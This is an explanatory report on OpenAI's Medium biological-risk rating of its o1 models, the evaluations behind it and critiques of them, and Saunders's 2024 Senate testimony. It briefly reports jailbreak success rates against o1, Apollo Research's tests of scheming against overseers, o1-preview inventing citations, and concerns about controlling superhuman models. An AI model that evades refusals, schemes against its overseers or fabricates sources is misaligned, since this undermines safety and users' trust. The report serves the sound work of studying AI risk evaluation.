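# The o1 biological risk rating and William Saunders's Senate testimony of September 2024

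## The hearing, the system card and OpenAI's risk levels

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released two AI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, along with a safety report called a system card. In the card, OpenAI (2024) rated both models "Medium" for biological threat creation, the second of four levels on its own scale. Five days later William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called the new system the first to show "steps towards biological weapons risk". The episode raises the questions of whether Saunders conveyed OpenAI's finding accurately and whether his testimony affected later legislation.

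The o1 rating almost certainly did not prompt the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, announced the hearing in a press release with Saunders already on the witness list. The distribution service Public (2024) dates the release 12 September, the same day as the system card. The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The other three witnesses were Helen Toner of Georgetown University, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024).

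### What a system card is

Mitchell had helped to invent the model card, from which system cards descend. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each model they release, setting out its intended uses, how they tested it and how well it performed. Its worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. The paper focused mainly on uneven performance and did not discuss weapons. Researchers had shown that commercial face recognition made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, so the paper called for results broken down by race, sex and age.

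By 2024 the documents had grown much longer and covered a wider range of harms. In the o1 card OpenAI reported how often the models refused harmful requests, how well they resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round those refusals), how often they made things up and whether they stereotyped people. The biological rating appears in a separate part on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's web page for the card now shows a version updated on 5 December 2024, so the September PDF is the one to compare with the testimony.

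No US law required OpenAI to publish any of this, but the company had promised to do so in July 2023, when it and other AI developers agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text, in which the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new model more powerful than those already on the market. The reports would include safety tests "in areas such as dangerous capabilities", but only as far as the companies judged it responsible to disclose them.

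OpenAI gave outsiders some access to o1. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested whether the models could scheme against their overseers. METR, a research non-profit, tested how well they could carry out long tasks on their own. It received o1-preview on 3 September and stopped testing on 9 September, and could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities in that time. Outside scientists also tried the models on laboratory science. But OpenAI itself wrote the scale for biological risk, chose the tests and assigned the rating.

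*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as companies "grading their own homework" and notes its "checkered track record in many industries". It adds that readers can seldom tell from public reports whether a company softened or withheld bad results. This criticism is of AI developers in general. About a month after the release, Luca Righetti, then employed by the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a sharp critique of OpenAI's biological tests, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. But he also said that he could check the company's reasoning only because it had published so much, and that other developers published much less.

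### The Preparedness Framework

The scale comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy dated 18 December 2023 and still in force at the time of the hearing. It deals with catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of severe harm or death to many people. The company chose four categories to track:

- cybersecurity, meaning help with breaking into or disrupting computer systems;
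- CBRN, meaning help with creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do;
- model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself or do AI research without people directing it.

OpenAI scores a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, and the model's overall grade is its highest category score. A rise in any one category is enough to trigger the company's obligations. For o1, OpenAI tested the CBRN category almost entirely through biology because it said biological threats have "the lowest barriers to entry". "Medium for CBRN" and "Medium for biological threat creation" therefore refer to the same rating.

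OpenAI gives every model two scores in each category. The pre-mitigation score rates the model without its safety training, and OpenAI said it would look for the worst case, including by training special versions of the model for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation score rates the model with its safeguards in place. A model that can give detailed information about pathogens could score High before mitigation but Medium afterward if it reliably refuses to give that information. The pre-mitigation score determines how well OpenAI must protect the model from theft, since a thief might remove the safeguards, and the post-mitigation score determines whether OpenAI can release it.

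OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the tests and compares the results with "indicators", test results it has matched to risk levels in advance. When a model reaches an indicator or comes close, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, reviews the data and decides the risk level. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members in consultation with the board. The group also recommends how to respond, but the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision and can do so without involving the group. The board can reverse the decision.

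The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board also reviewed the o1 safety results, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which OpenAI published the day before the hearing. In the same post, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent body of the board with authority to delay a release.

OpenAI also promised that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations at intervals the Safety Advisory Group would set, or when leadership or the board asked. It did not specify a minimum frequency for these audits.

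### The four CBRN levels

OpenAI gave a definition and a reason for each level. In slightly shortened form they run as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Provide relevant information with "comparable utility to existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines | Little changes, because those resources already exist |
| Medium | Provide "meaningfully improved assistance" that makes existing experts better able to create a known threat | Experts may learn critical details faster, but they already have the expertise, and a reputation to lose |
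| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or give meaningful help that enables anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat | Many more people could create a threat, and defences such as vaccines are much weaker against novel ones |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or enable anyone at all to create a known one, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention when connected to equipment | A threat of this kind could cause millions of deaths, and automation could allow attacks on an unprecedented scale |

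A model is rated Medium if it helps experts create known threats. A model that gives a student the same quality of help is rated High, as is one that helps an expert create a new threat. A summary of a Medium rating that leaves out "expert" or "known" therefore describes a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI rated.

OpenAI did not say how much better a model's help must be before it counts as "meaningfully improved". For cybersecurity, it gave the example of a model that saves skilled attackers more than half their time on key tasks. For CBRN, it outlined an experiment in which people with doctorates, and separately undergraduates, attempt a task with a search engine alone or with a search engine and a GPT model, but it put the letter X where the percentages would go. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to revise them.

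In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the policy existed and thought it better than he had expected. He also found it very vague in places, thought the Critical thresholds were too high, and said it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the metrics. OpenAI has published no number for "meaningfully", so the boundary between Medium and High depends largely on the Safety Advisory Group's judgement.

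### What a step from Medium to High would have changed

OpenAI's rules allow it to deploy a model only if the model's post-mitigation score is Medium or below in every category, and to develop a model further only if that score is High or below. OpenAI (2024) repeated the deployment rule in a safety update of 21 May, four months before o1 came out.

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group had concluded that o1-preview, before mitigation, could meaningfully help someone with one introductory biology course. OpenAI would have had to follow the same steps as in the framework's worked example of a model that scores High on persuasion. It could not have released the model until safeguards brought the risk back to Medium. Its options included training the model to refuse more requests, removing dangerous material from the training data, or limiting access to trusted users. It would also have had to strengthen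 its security against theft, perhaps by restricting access to a short list of named staff. It would then have retested the model with the safeguards in place. In the worked example, an outside audit confirms the result before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". OpenAI could have kept developing the model throughout, because the framework's development rule halts work only when the risk is above High.

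*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* points out that OpenAI had made no commitment to do anything special for a model rated Medium. Moving from Low to Medium brought the company some awkward publicity at most, while moving from Medium to High could have delayed a flagship product. The worry about a company grading itself therefore applies much more to the upper boundary than to the lower one.

The Safety Advisory Group gave both o1 models the same rating after mitigation as before it, "to err on the side of caution", so the existing safety training did not lower their official score. If the group had rated them High before mitigation and applied the same caution, it would have rated them High afterwards too, and the release rule would have blocked the launch. That outcome is not certain, because the group might well have examined the safeguards more closely with a launch at stake.

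OpenAI had imposed all of these commitments on itself. It described the framework as a "living document", and its leadership could approve changes, which the board could reverse. OpenAI changed the policy in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* tied safeguards to High and Critical thresholds.

### The starting point: GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, rated the company's previous flagship model, GPT-4o, Low for biological threats. Five weeks later, OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium.

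In the main test of GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, and they covered every main stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. In an automated test of practical know-how and troubleshooting, GPT-4o scored 69 per cent when the testers took its most common answer out of ten attempts.

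The model was rated Low, but it still improved novices' scores in the experiment. On Righetti's reading of the results, novices scored 20 to 30 per cent with the internet alone and 50 to 70 per cent with the model's help, while experts with the internet scored only 30 to 50 per cent. That is a large gain for a model whose rating implies that it is about as useful as a search engine. OpenAI may have given the gain little weight because answering written questions is very different from making a pathogen. But the company stated no pass mark in its account of the test, so the Low rating is a less secure baseline than it appears.

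GPT-4o was already rated Medium overall because of its persuasion score. Its written arguments had shifted people's political opinions more than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons, which OpenAI judged just enough for a Medium rating. The o1 models were also rated Medium overall. The overall rating therefore did not change between August and September, and only the CBRN score rose, from Low to Medium.

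## What OpenAI's tests of o1 found on biological threats

In the September card, OpenAI wrote that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", which was enough for a Medium rating. It called this risk "limited" because such experts already know a lot, but added that the ability might be an early sign of what later models would do. It also wrote that the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

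OpenAI had better evidence for its statement about experts than for its statement about non-experts. Biologists judged the models' answers and worked with o1-preview for a week, and their verdicts support the first statement fairly well. No non-expert took part in any of the biological tests OpenAI reported. For the second statement, the company relied on multiple-choice questions and a general argument about laboratory work.

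### The evidence for Medium

OpenAI first gave the models long written questions about creating a biological threat. It wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, as in its August tests of GPT-4o, and they again covered five stages. A copy of o1-preview without safety training marked the answers. OpenAI checked the marks against a biosecurity expert's judgement and made adjustments after the expert's comments. Both o1 models did well on the four stages that involve physical work, often much better than GPT-4o, but poorly on the idea stage. The marking is a weak point because o1-preview was grading its own answers, and an automatic marker may favour answers that resemble its own.

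OpenAI then asked 44 expert biologists to compare pairs of answers, one from a model and one from a human expert. They chose the better answer for accuracy, for ease of understanding and for how easily someone could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. OpenAI picked each human answer at random from the three best that experts with internet access had given during the GPT-4o tests, and formatted it to even out differences of style. The biologists made 5,575 comparisons across five model versions. The table gives the share in which they preferred the model's answer, for models without safety training.

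| Judged on | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Ease of understanding | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% |
| Ease of carrying out in a laboratory | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% |

o1-preview was preferred in 72.4 per cent of its comparisons with human experts, and GPT-4o in 51.5 per cent. The two models were not compared directly with each other. Nobody carried out the procedures, so the last row shows only what biologists thought of a written plan.

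GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low a month earlier, matched or beat the human answers on all three criteria. OpenAI evidently required more than writing as well as an expert for a Medium rating, and considered winning about 70 per cent of the time sufficient. It did not say where between those results it set the threshold.

In a smaller trial, six biologists had a week to answer the long questions and could converse with o1-preview, again without its safety training. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet and said it sped up their searches. Two said it significantly helped by providing information they would not have found online. The biologists also reported that it invented citations and had trouble with very long protocols (step-by-step laboratory procedures), and some preferred the internet for narrow questions. OpenAI reported these opinions but gave no scores for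 the experts with and without the model.

OpenAI's Medium rating seems reasonable on this evidence, although neither trial measured quite what its definition of Medium describes. The comparisons show that o1-preview often wrote better answers than an expert, but not that experts do better work with its help. Experts did use the model in the week-long trial, but there were only six of them and the published result is a survey. The results of the two trials are consistent with each other and with those from the long questions. Outside scientists who tried the models for OpenAI also found them significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining laboratory protocols.

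The public never had access to the models that produced these results. OpenAI published no overall win rates for the versions with safety training because they consistently refused to answer at certain stages. Those refusals could have justified a lower post-mitigation rating, but the Safety Advisory Group cautiously left it at Medium. Jailbreak tests reported in the card support that decision. When outside testers used automated jailbreaks on requests the models had first refused, o1-preview resisted only 44 per cent of the time and o1-mini 15 per cent. These figures cover many kinds of harmful requests, but they suggest that a determined user could often have got past a refusal.

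### Tests of laboratory skill

The remaining tests concerned practical work. In one set, OpenAI gave the models a computer interface and asked them to do jobs a laboratory assistant might do, such as finding a published genetic sequence or ordering DNA. Each version had ten attempts at each job. The o1-preview model scored 100 per cent at finding the sequence with one set-up, but zero with a web browser built by the testing company Ranger. The same browser raised o1-mini's score on the DNA order from zero to 100 per cent. The versions without safety training failed at every job, and the older GPT-4 Turbo did best overall.

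OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work. The scores vary so much with the software around the model that they may reflect that software as much as o1. They also help little in deciding between a Medium and a High rating, because OpenAI's framework places automation of the whole process at the Critical level, and a model unable to order anything online could still coach a student well at a laboratory bench.

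Three sets of multiple-choice questions come closer to that line:

- ProtocolQA, with 108 questions, presents a laboratory protocol that contains an error or leaves something out, and asks what would fix it.
- Cloning Scenarios, with 33 questions, describes experiments that cut, copy and join pieces of DNA over many steps, and asks about planning them or about the result.
- The tacit-knowledge set, which OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, asks about things that people usually learn from colleagues or from trying a protocol themselves.

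The first two sets belong to LAB-Bench, a public collection from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI called them "an early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks". A wet lab is one where people handle chemicals and living material. OpenAI was still developing full laboratory trials with Los Alamos National Laboratory when it released o1-preview. In the table below, each model answered every question 32 times and OpenAI scored its most common answer. The expert figures for the first two sets come from FutureHouse and are not in OpenAI's card.

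| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safety training | Near-final o1-preview with safety training | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | about 79% |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | about 60% |
| Tacit knowledge | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | not reported |

OpenAI ran most of its tests on a near-final version of o1-preview. It reported that the released version scored 81 per cent on ProtocolQA, almost eight points higher than the near-final one. It gave no final score for the other two sets, although it said it had noted improvements "where appropriate".

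OpenAI described o1-preview without safety training as "non-trivially outperforming GPT-4o" on the tacit-knowledge questions because it scored 2.4 points higher. But its score was no higher than GPT-4o's August score of 69 per cent, which OpenAI based on ten answers to each question instead of 32. With safety training, near-final o1-preview scored the same as GPT-4o.

The models scored almost the same on the cloning questions. GPT-4o, both versions of o1-mini, and o1-preview without safety training each scored 39.4 per cent, or 13 questions out of 33, and near-final o1-preview got 12. Luca Righetti drew attention to the tie in his critique of these tests and wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement. He counted 41 questions in the set, while OpenAI reported 33. With so few questions, each is worth about three percentage points, which makes ties more likely, but four identical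 scores out of five are still odd.

### Righetti's objection

Righetti published his critique on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He wrote that o1-preview had launched "last month", but Ghost's *Planned Obsolescence* listing dates the piece 21 November 2024. He challenged OpenAI's statement that the models could not meaningfully help novices, which kept o1-preview out of the High category. He did not dispute the Medium rating.

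He had set out the underlying logic that August in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. Most tests of dangerous abilities are much easier than the real task. If a model fails an easy test, it probably cannot do the harder task either, so the developer has some reason to be reassured. Safety researchers call this reasoning an "inability argument", meaning that the system is safe because it cannot do the harm. If the model passes, nobody learns much, because many obstacles may still stand between a good test result and a working weapon.

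An inability argument therefore works only if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. Someone who cannot swim a length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but someone who can swim a length may still be unable to swim the Channel. Failing to break a world record would not show that a swimmer is unable to cross the Channel, since breaking the record may be harder. Righetti applied both conditions to the three multiple-choice sets, taking the real task to be coaching a novice through laboratory work.

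ProtocolQA meets the first condition, because recognising the right correction in a list is easier than working out what went wrong on someone's bench. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence for OpenAI. But the released version of o1-preview scored 81 per cent, while experts who could search the web scored about 79. Even the 74.5 per cent in OpenAI's chart is only about five questions short of the experts, and OpenAI did not make clear whether the model had web access. In August, about three weeks before OpenAI published the 81 per cent score, Righetti had asked readers to suppose that a model passed this kind of test "next year".

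A second troubleshooting test, BioLP-Bench, gave a similar result. Righetti reports that GPT-4o scored 17 per cent on it and o1-preview 36 per cent, compared with an estimated 38 per cent for experts.

The tacit-knowledge set is harder to judge because OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific released no sample questions and OpenAI gave no human score. Hard multiple-choice sets often contain faulty questions, which lower the best score anyone can reach. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 74 per cent have uncontroversially correct answers, and in the virology part of MMLU, another question set, only 43 per cent are free of errors. If Gryphon's set had similar flaws, Righetti argued, o1-preview's score of 69 per cent might already have matched the experts. An average could also hide high scores on some kinds of threat and low scores on others. The missing human score seems the easiest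 of these problems to have avoided, since OpenAI already had dozens of biologists working on its evaluations.

Cloning Scenarios is the only set on which o1-preview clearly trailed the experts, by about seven questions out of 33. Random guessing would score about 20 per cent, so the model scored roughly halfway between guessing and the experts. The true gap may be larger, because FutureHouse thought its experts could have scored higher with more effort. FutureHouse wrote the questions to test whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and each one typically takes an expert between 10 minutes and an hour with specialised software. Some biological threats involve simpler cloning, and some chemical or biological threats involve none, so a model could do badly on this set and still be useful to a novice.

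Righetti also doubted that 39.4 per cent was the best o1-preview could do. The experts, unlike the model, had DNA software and could break a problem into pieces. He pointed out that novices in OpenAI's August experiment did much better on long biology questions with GPT-4o's help. In the September card, GPT-4o working alone scored close to zero on what seem to be similar questions. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a model's solo score can be a poor guide to what a person can do with its help.

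He would have liked OpenAI to estimate how far scores might rise as people learned to use the model. Anthropic had done this for its Claude 3 model, estimating a 30 per cent chance that it would cross a warning threshold within three months. OpenAI later conceded the general point. The December update of the card called the company's evaluations "a lower bound for potential risks", as Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, but ruling out a danger requires an upper bound.

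Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High, and he did not know whether OpenAI could tell either. He had a connection to the tests, because his employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, had funded FutureHouse's work on LAB-Bench. That funding gave him no obvious motive to understate what the benchmark could prove.

### What speaks for OpenAI's judgement

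The best argument for OpenAI is that making a biological threat takes manual skill. The company gave this as its reason for keeping the models below High, and the argument does not depend on the multiple-choice scores. Righetti himself had described the difficulty in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. Someone who has never used a pipette may measure tiny volumes badly or contaminate a sample, and learning to do better often takes months of working beside experienced scientists. A novice may also not know what to ask a model, or how to act on a correct answer. If this is right, a model could score 100 per cent on ProtocolQA and most novices using it would still be unable to make a biological threat.

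It is unclear how strong this argument is. A reader of Righetti's August post who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern called the barrier "a very thin line of defense". OpenAI's definition of High also concerns people with basic training, some of whom will have handled a pipette. The outside scientists' judgment, reported in the card's appendix, that o1-preview's laboratory protocols were "comprehensive enough for novices" also seems to conflict with the card's summary. The two statements can both be true, because a novice can follow a clear protocol and still fail. But OpenAI needed to show that the remaining difficulty was large, and it had no laboratory results to support that.

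Other evidence gives OpenAI more support. The same scientists found that o1-preview could not design DNA constructs without outside tools and made basic mistakes, such as losing count of positions in a sequence. It did better with tools, but these needed a great deal of manual work. These findings fit the low cloning score and make it less likely that a measurement fault fully explains it. OpenAI also had specialists in international security write prompts about planning real attacks, not only biological ones. The models either refused the most serious prompts or answered too poorly to give the attackers in these scenarios an advantage.

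Before Righetti published his critique, the American government's AI safety institute had partly tested his suggestion that DNA software might close the cloning gap. It and its British counterpart were examining Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o1-preview as one of the models for comparison. The American institute gave the models a programming environment with packages for handling DNA sequences and simulating cloning. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the software significantly improved o1-preview's results on questions about reading and manipulating sequences, but had "no clear effect" on cloning. This supports OpenAI's position, though not decisively, because the testers had tuned their set-up for Claude and had limited time.

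The multiple-choice format probably raised o1-preview's score too. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to FutureHouse's benchmark that mostly asks for open answers and makes models work with complete papers and data files. The original used multiple choice partly because it was easier to grade. Newer models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower on the harder version than on the original. An 81 per cent score on ProtocolQA therefore does not mean that o1-preview could have solved four out of five real laboratory problems. But the human experts also chose from a list of answers, so the comparison with them is less affected.

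These points make it plausible that Medium was the correct rating, but they don't make ProtocolQA good evidence for it. US AISI and UK AISI took much the same view of such tests as Righetti. They said multiple-choice sets can give a preliminary indication, especially when a model falls far short of trained experts, but evaluators need other methods once it reaches the experts' level. They recommended trials in which people perform practical laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. Righetti's ideal was a larger trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in a secure laboratory, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. He accepted that this might be too impractical or unethical to run as described, but thought developers should agree on the decisive test first and work backwards from it.

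OpenAI's sentence that the models "do not enable non-experts" was too firm compared with either proposal. The company could have written that it had no evidence that they did, and that it expected laboratory skill to remain an obstacle. The cloning gap was temporary. Laurent and colleagues report that later models have exceeded the human score on that set, though they repeat their original caveats about how they obtained that score.

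### OpenAI's later answers

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Righetti directly. It came closest in 2025, when it responded to a review of its tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose files anyone can download. OpenAI had requested the review from METR, the non-profit that had tested o1-preview's ability to work alone. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating and a justification for including ProtocolQA. According to METR (2025), OpenAI answered that it decides by "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". It defended ProtocolQA by saying that the test measured an ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure.

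That fairly describes how OpenAI's framework works, but it also means that outsiders cannot work out the rating from the published scores. OpenAI also told METR that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and that the company had since fixed the faults and rerun the models. METR does not say whether OpenAI had used the earlier version for o1. If it had, the 81 per cent was too high and o1-preview was further from expert level than it appeared from the published figures.

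METR asked about the criteria again after OpenAI had published its research on the model. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High biological and chemical capability, meaning cutoffs set before the tests. It did not tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR recorded this as a remaining concern in its published review, even though a non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over that review.

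## What was said about o1 at the hearing of 17 September 2024

Saunders raised the finding about o1's biological risk in a single sentence of his opening statement, and no senator asked him about it. Nobody at the hearing discussed how OpenAI had tested o1 for this risk. In a later answer, Saunders spoke about more dangerous models that could help novices make biological weapons, which readers could easily mistake for a description of o1.

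The fullest public account of the session is Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), which the news site Tech Policy Press published the next day. It is unofficial and lightly edited, and it contains some obvious errors, such as "GPT-01" for o1 and, in one place, "San Altman" for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Saunders's opening statement is also available in his own written text, so the wording of its sentence about o1 does not depend on the transcript.

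### The four witnesses

Saunders was the only former OpenAI employee among the witnesses, whom Blumenthal introduced as insiders. He had worked on the company's alignment team, later called Superalignment, which studied how people could understand and control AI systems. He resigned in February 2024, seven months before o1's release, because he thought OpenAI was not preparing adequately for the systems it was trying to build.

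Saunders had left OpenAI by the time it released and rated o1, and he described the system to the senators as one the company had announced a few days earlier. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he had inside information about it. He spoke from experience on other matters, telling the senators, for example, that for long periods he or hundreds of his colleagues could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

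From 2021 until November 2023, Helen Toner sat on the board of the non-profit that governs OpenAI. In *Written testimony*, Toner (2024) said the experience had taught her how "fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

The other two witnesses were Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Mitchell had joined Google in 2016 and started its Ethical AI team. By the time of the hearing she worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but she testified in a personal capacity. Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on teams concerned with election interference and responsible AI. He had since helped draft two California bills on election deepfakes, which were awaiting the governor's signature.

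In *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) placed Toner and Saunders in AI safety, which is mainly about future systems powerful enough to escape human control. He placed Mitchell and Harris nearer to AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias and deepfakes. People in the two fields often quarrel, and he was pleased that all four witnesses agreed on the need for regulation and whistleblower protection.

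In the transcript, only Saunders mentions o1 or biological weapons. Toner's written statement does not mention o1 either. Mitchell's *Written Testimony* (2024) comes closest to the subject in its general advice. It recommends system cards that ordinary readers can understand, and testing by specialists in high-risk fields, including weapons, before developers deploy systems widely. It also argues that developers could predict many dangerous abilities by examining the training data, since a model trained on bomb-making instructions will probably be able to produce such instructions. Mitchell does not apply any of this to o1 or its system card.

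### Saunders's opening statement

Saunders began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He said companies were making rapid progress towards it and gave the new system, which he called "GPT-o1", as an example. He said he had trained for years in high school for an international computer science competition, and that OpenAI had now gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. The new system had done better than he had, in an area relevant to his job.

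Saunders then said significant gaps remained, but he believed it was plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years". At the end of the hearing, he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, but said it would probably take longer.

Saunders said that AGI would transform the economy and employment, and that it could also cause catastrophic harm by carrying out cyberattacks on its own or by "assisting in the creation of novel biological weapons". He then called o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", on the grounds that it was "capable of helping experts in planning to reproduce a known biological threat".

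Saunders then said that without rigorous tests, developers might miss "this kind of dangerous capability". He said OpenAI had pioneered parts of this testing but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and he saw a real risk that it would miss important dangerous capabilities in future systems. The rest of his statement covered the theft of models, the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, whistleblower protection and regulation.

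Saunders changed a few words of his written testimony when he spoke. For instance, he accused OpenAI of prioritising "speed of deployment", where the written version has only "deployment". The o1 sentence is the same in both versions. Blumenthal placed the witnesses' full written testimony in the record, assuming they had shortened it for delivery, but Saunders had read out nearly all of his. The only substantial addition in the written version is an open letter by AI company employees about their right to warn the public. He did not submit a longer statement explaining the biological finding.

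Saunders does not use the terms "Medium" or "system card" in his written statement or in the hearing transcript. His opening statement described what o1 could do for an expert, but did not mention that OpenAI grades its models on a scale, that it had rated this ability, or that its rules allowed release at that rating. Accounts that say he reported a "Medium" rating to the Senate take that detail from the system card.

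The sentence about o1 connected Saunders's prediction about AGI, which did not yet exist, to a model the public could already use. But the AGI sentence was about creating new weapons, while the o1 sentence was about helping experts plan to reproduce a known threat. The phrase "steps towards" only hints at this difference, and someone who heard the two sentences together might well have concluded that o1 could help invent a weapon.

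Saunders also used the sentence to introduce his case for testing, though the example was slightly awkward for him. OpenAI had looked for this ability, found it and published the result, which is good evidence that developers need to test for such things but not that OpenAI neglects to do so. Saunders criticized the company's past conduct and feared what later systems might do, but he did not claim that it had rushed its tests of o1 or missed anything in them. Because of those concerns, he asked that regulation require third-party testing before and after deployment, with the results shared.

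The evidence for haste came later in the hearing and concerned other models or the company in general. Saunders told Blumenthal that OpenAI often promised customers a release date first and then worked out how much safety testing to do, subject to office politics. Toner said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. She also cited complaints from people inside OpenAI that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments before it launched GPT-4o, one day ahead of a rival Google event. Toner had left OpenAI's board before that launch and was relying on public reports.

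No witness mentioned how little time METR had spent testing o1-preview. The short testing time would have been more direct evidence about the model Saunders had just described, although METR tested the model's ability to work alone rather than its knowledge of biology.

### "High risk models" and the Preparedness Framework

In his second round of questions, Blumenthal read out a post by Jan Leike, the former head of Superalignment, who had left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He thought the company should put much more effort into security, preparedness and related problems, and he was not confident that it was on course to solve them. Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether they agreed.

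Blumenthal turned first to Saunders, who had worked under Leike for much of his time at OpenAI. Saunders took Leike to mean that the company was not ready for models with significant catastrophic risks, "such as high risk models under the preparedness framework". He said such models could "start to assist novices in creating biological weapons" or carry out unprecedented kinds of cyberattack.

Saunders said that OpenAI would first have to secure such a model so that nobody could steal it before the company had worked out what it could do. It would then have to find a way to release a system that many people wanted to use for good purposes but that could sometimes help someone construct a biological weapon. He said that training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough, because users could find a way to jailbreak every current system. OpenAI would also need a way to handle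 models that might be smarter than the people supervising them.

This is the only time Saunders names the Preparedness Framework in the transcript. His description of the High level was loose but correct, since OpenAI's definition includes meaningful help for people with only basic training. But he was talking about what OpenAI would need in the future, "once we reach the point where catastrophic risk is possible", and he did not mention o1. Combining this answer with his opening statement would wrongly suggest that he told the senators o1 could help novices.

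Saunders did not say that he placed o1 below High, but a listener who knew the framework could have inferred it from his statement that o1 helped experts. No senator asked him which level OpenAI's current models had reached, which would probably have led him to state the rating.

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold back innovation, and Saunders described the same kind of policy again without naming it. He said the emerging idea was to test systems for dangerous capabilities and add requirements only when a system reached a set level. Some companies had begun to accept such rules voluntarily, but no law enforced them. He worried about what a company would do if it had spent billions of dollars on a system and then found that safety concerns remained or that someone had rushed the tests. He wanted companies to know the requirements in advance. He did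 not return to the o1 finding, though it would have illustrated this kind of test.

Toner also discussed the framework when Hawley asked about her earlier statement that Altman had given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said she had been thinking of the shared safety board and Microsoft's launch in India. OpenAI had since introduced the Preparedness Framework. She thought the idea behind it was good, and said it would be "great" to the extent that the company followed it. But people had raised concerns about how well OpenAI could comply with it, and the company had reassigned the respected expert it had hired to run the Preparedness team. She worried that the team would now have less influence.

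She mentioned the framework only in a footnote to her written statement, alongside similar policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She called all three voluntary "if-then commitments", meaning promises to take certain precautions if a model shows certain abilities, and considered the approach helpful for government oversight.

In the main text she was more critical of the science on which such promises depend. She wrote that there were no agreed, scientifically grounded methods for assessing a model's risks, and that companies had no clarity about how much safety testing was sufficient. That criticism applies to the o1 rating as much as to any other, though she did not say so.

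### What the senators asked about

Seven senators questioned the panel in five-minute rounds. A vote was under way during part of the hearing, so Blumenthal and Hawley took turns chairing. Hendrix records the subjects of the senators' questions as follows.

| Senator | Main subjects of the questions |
|---|---|
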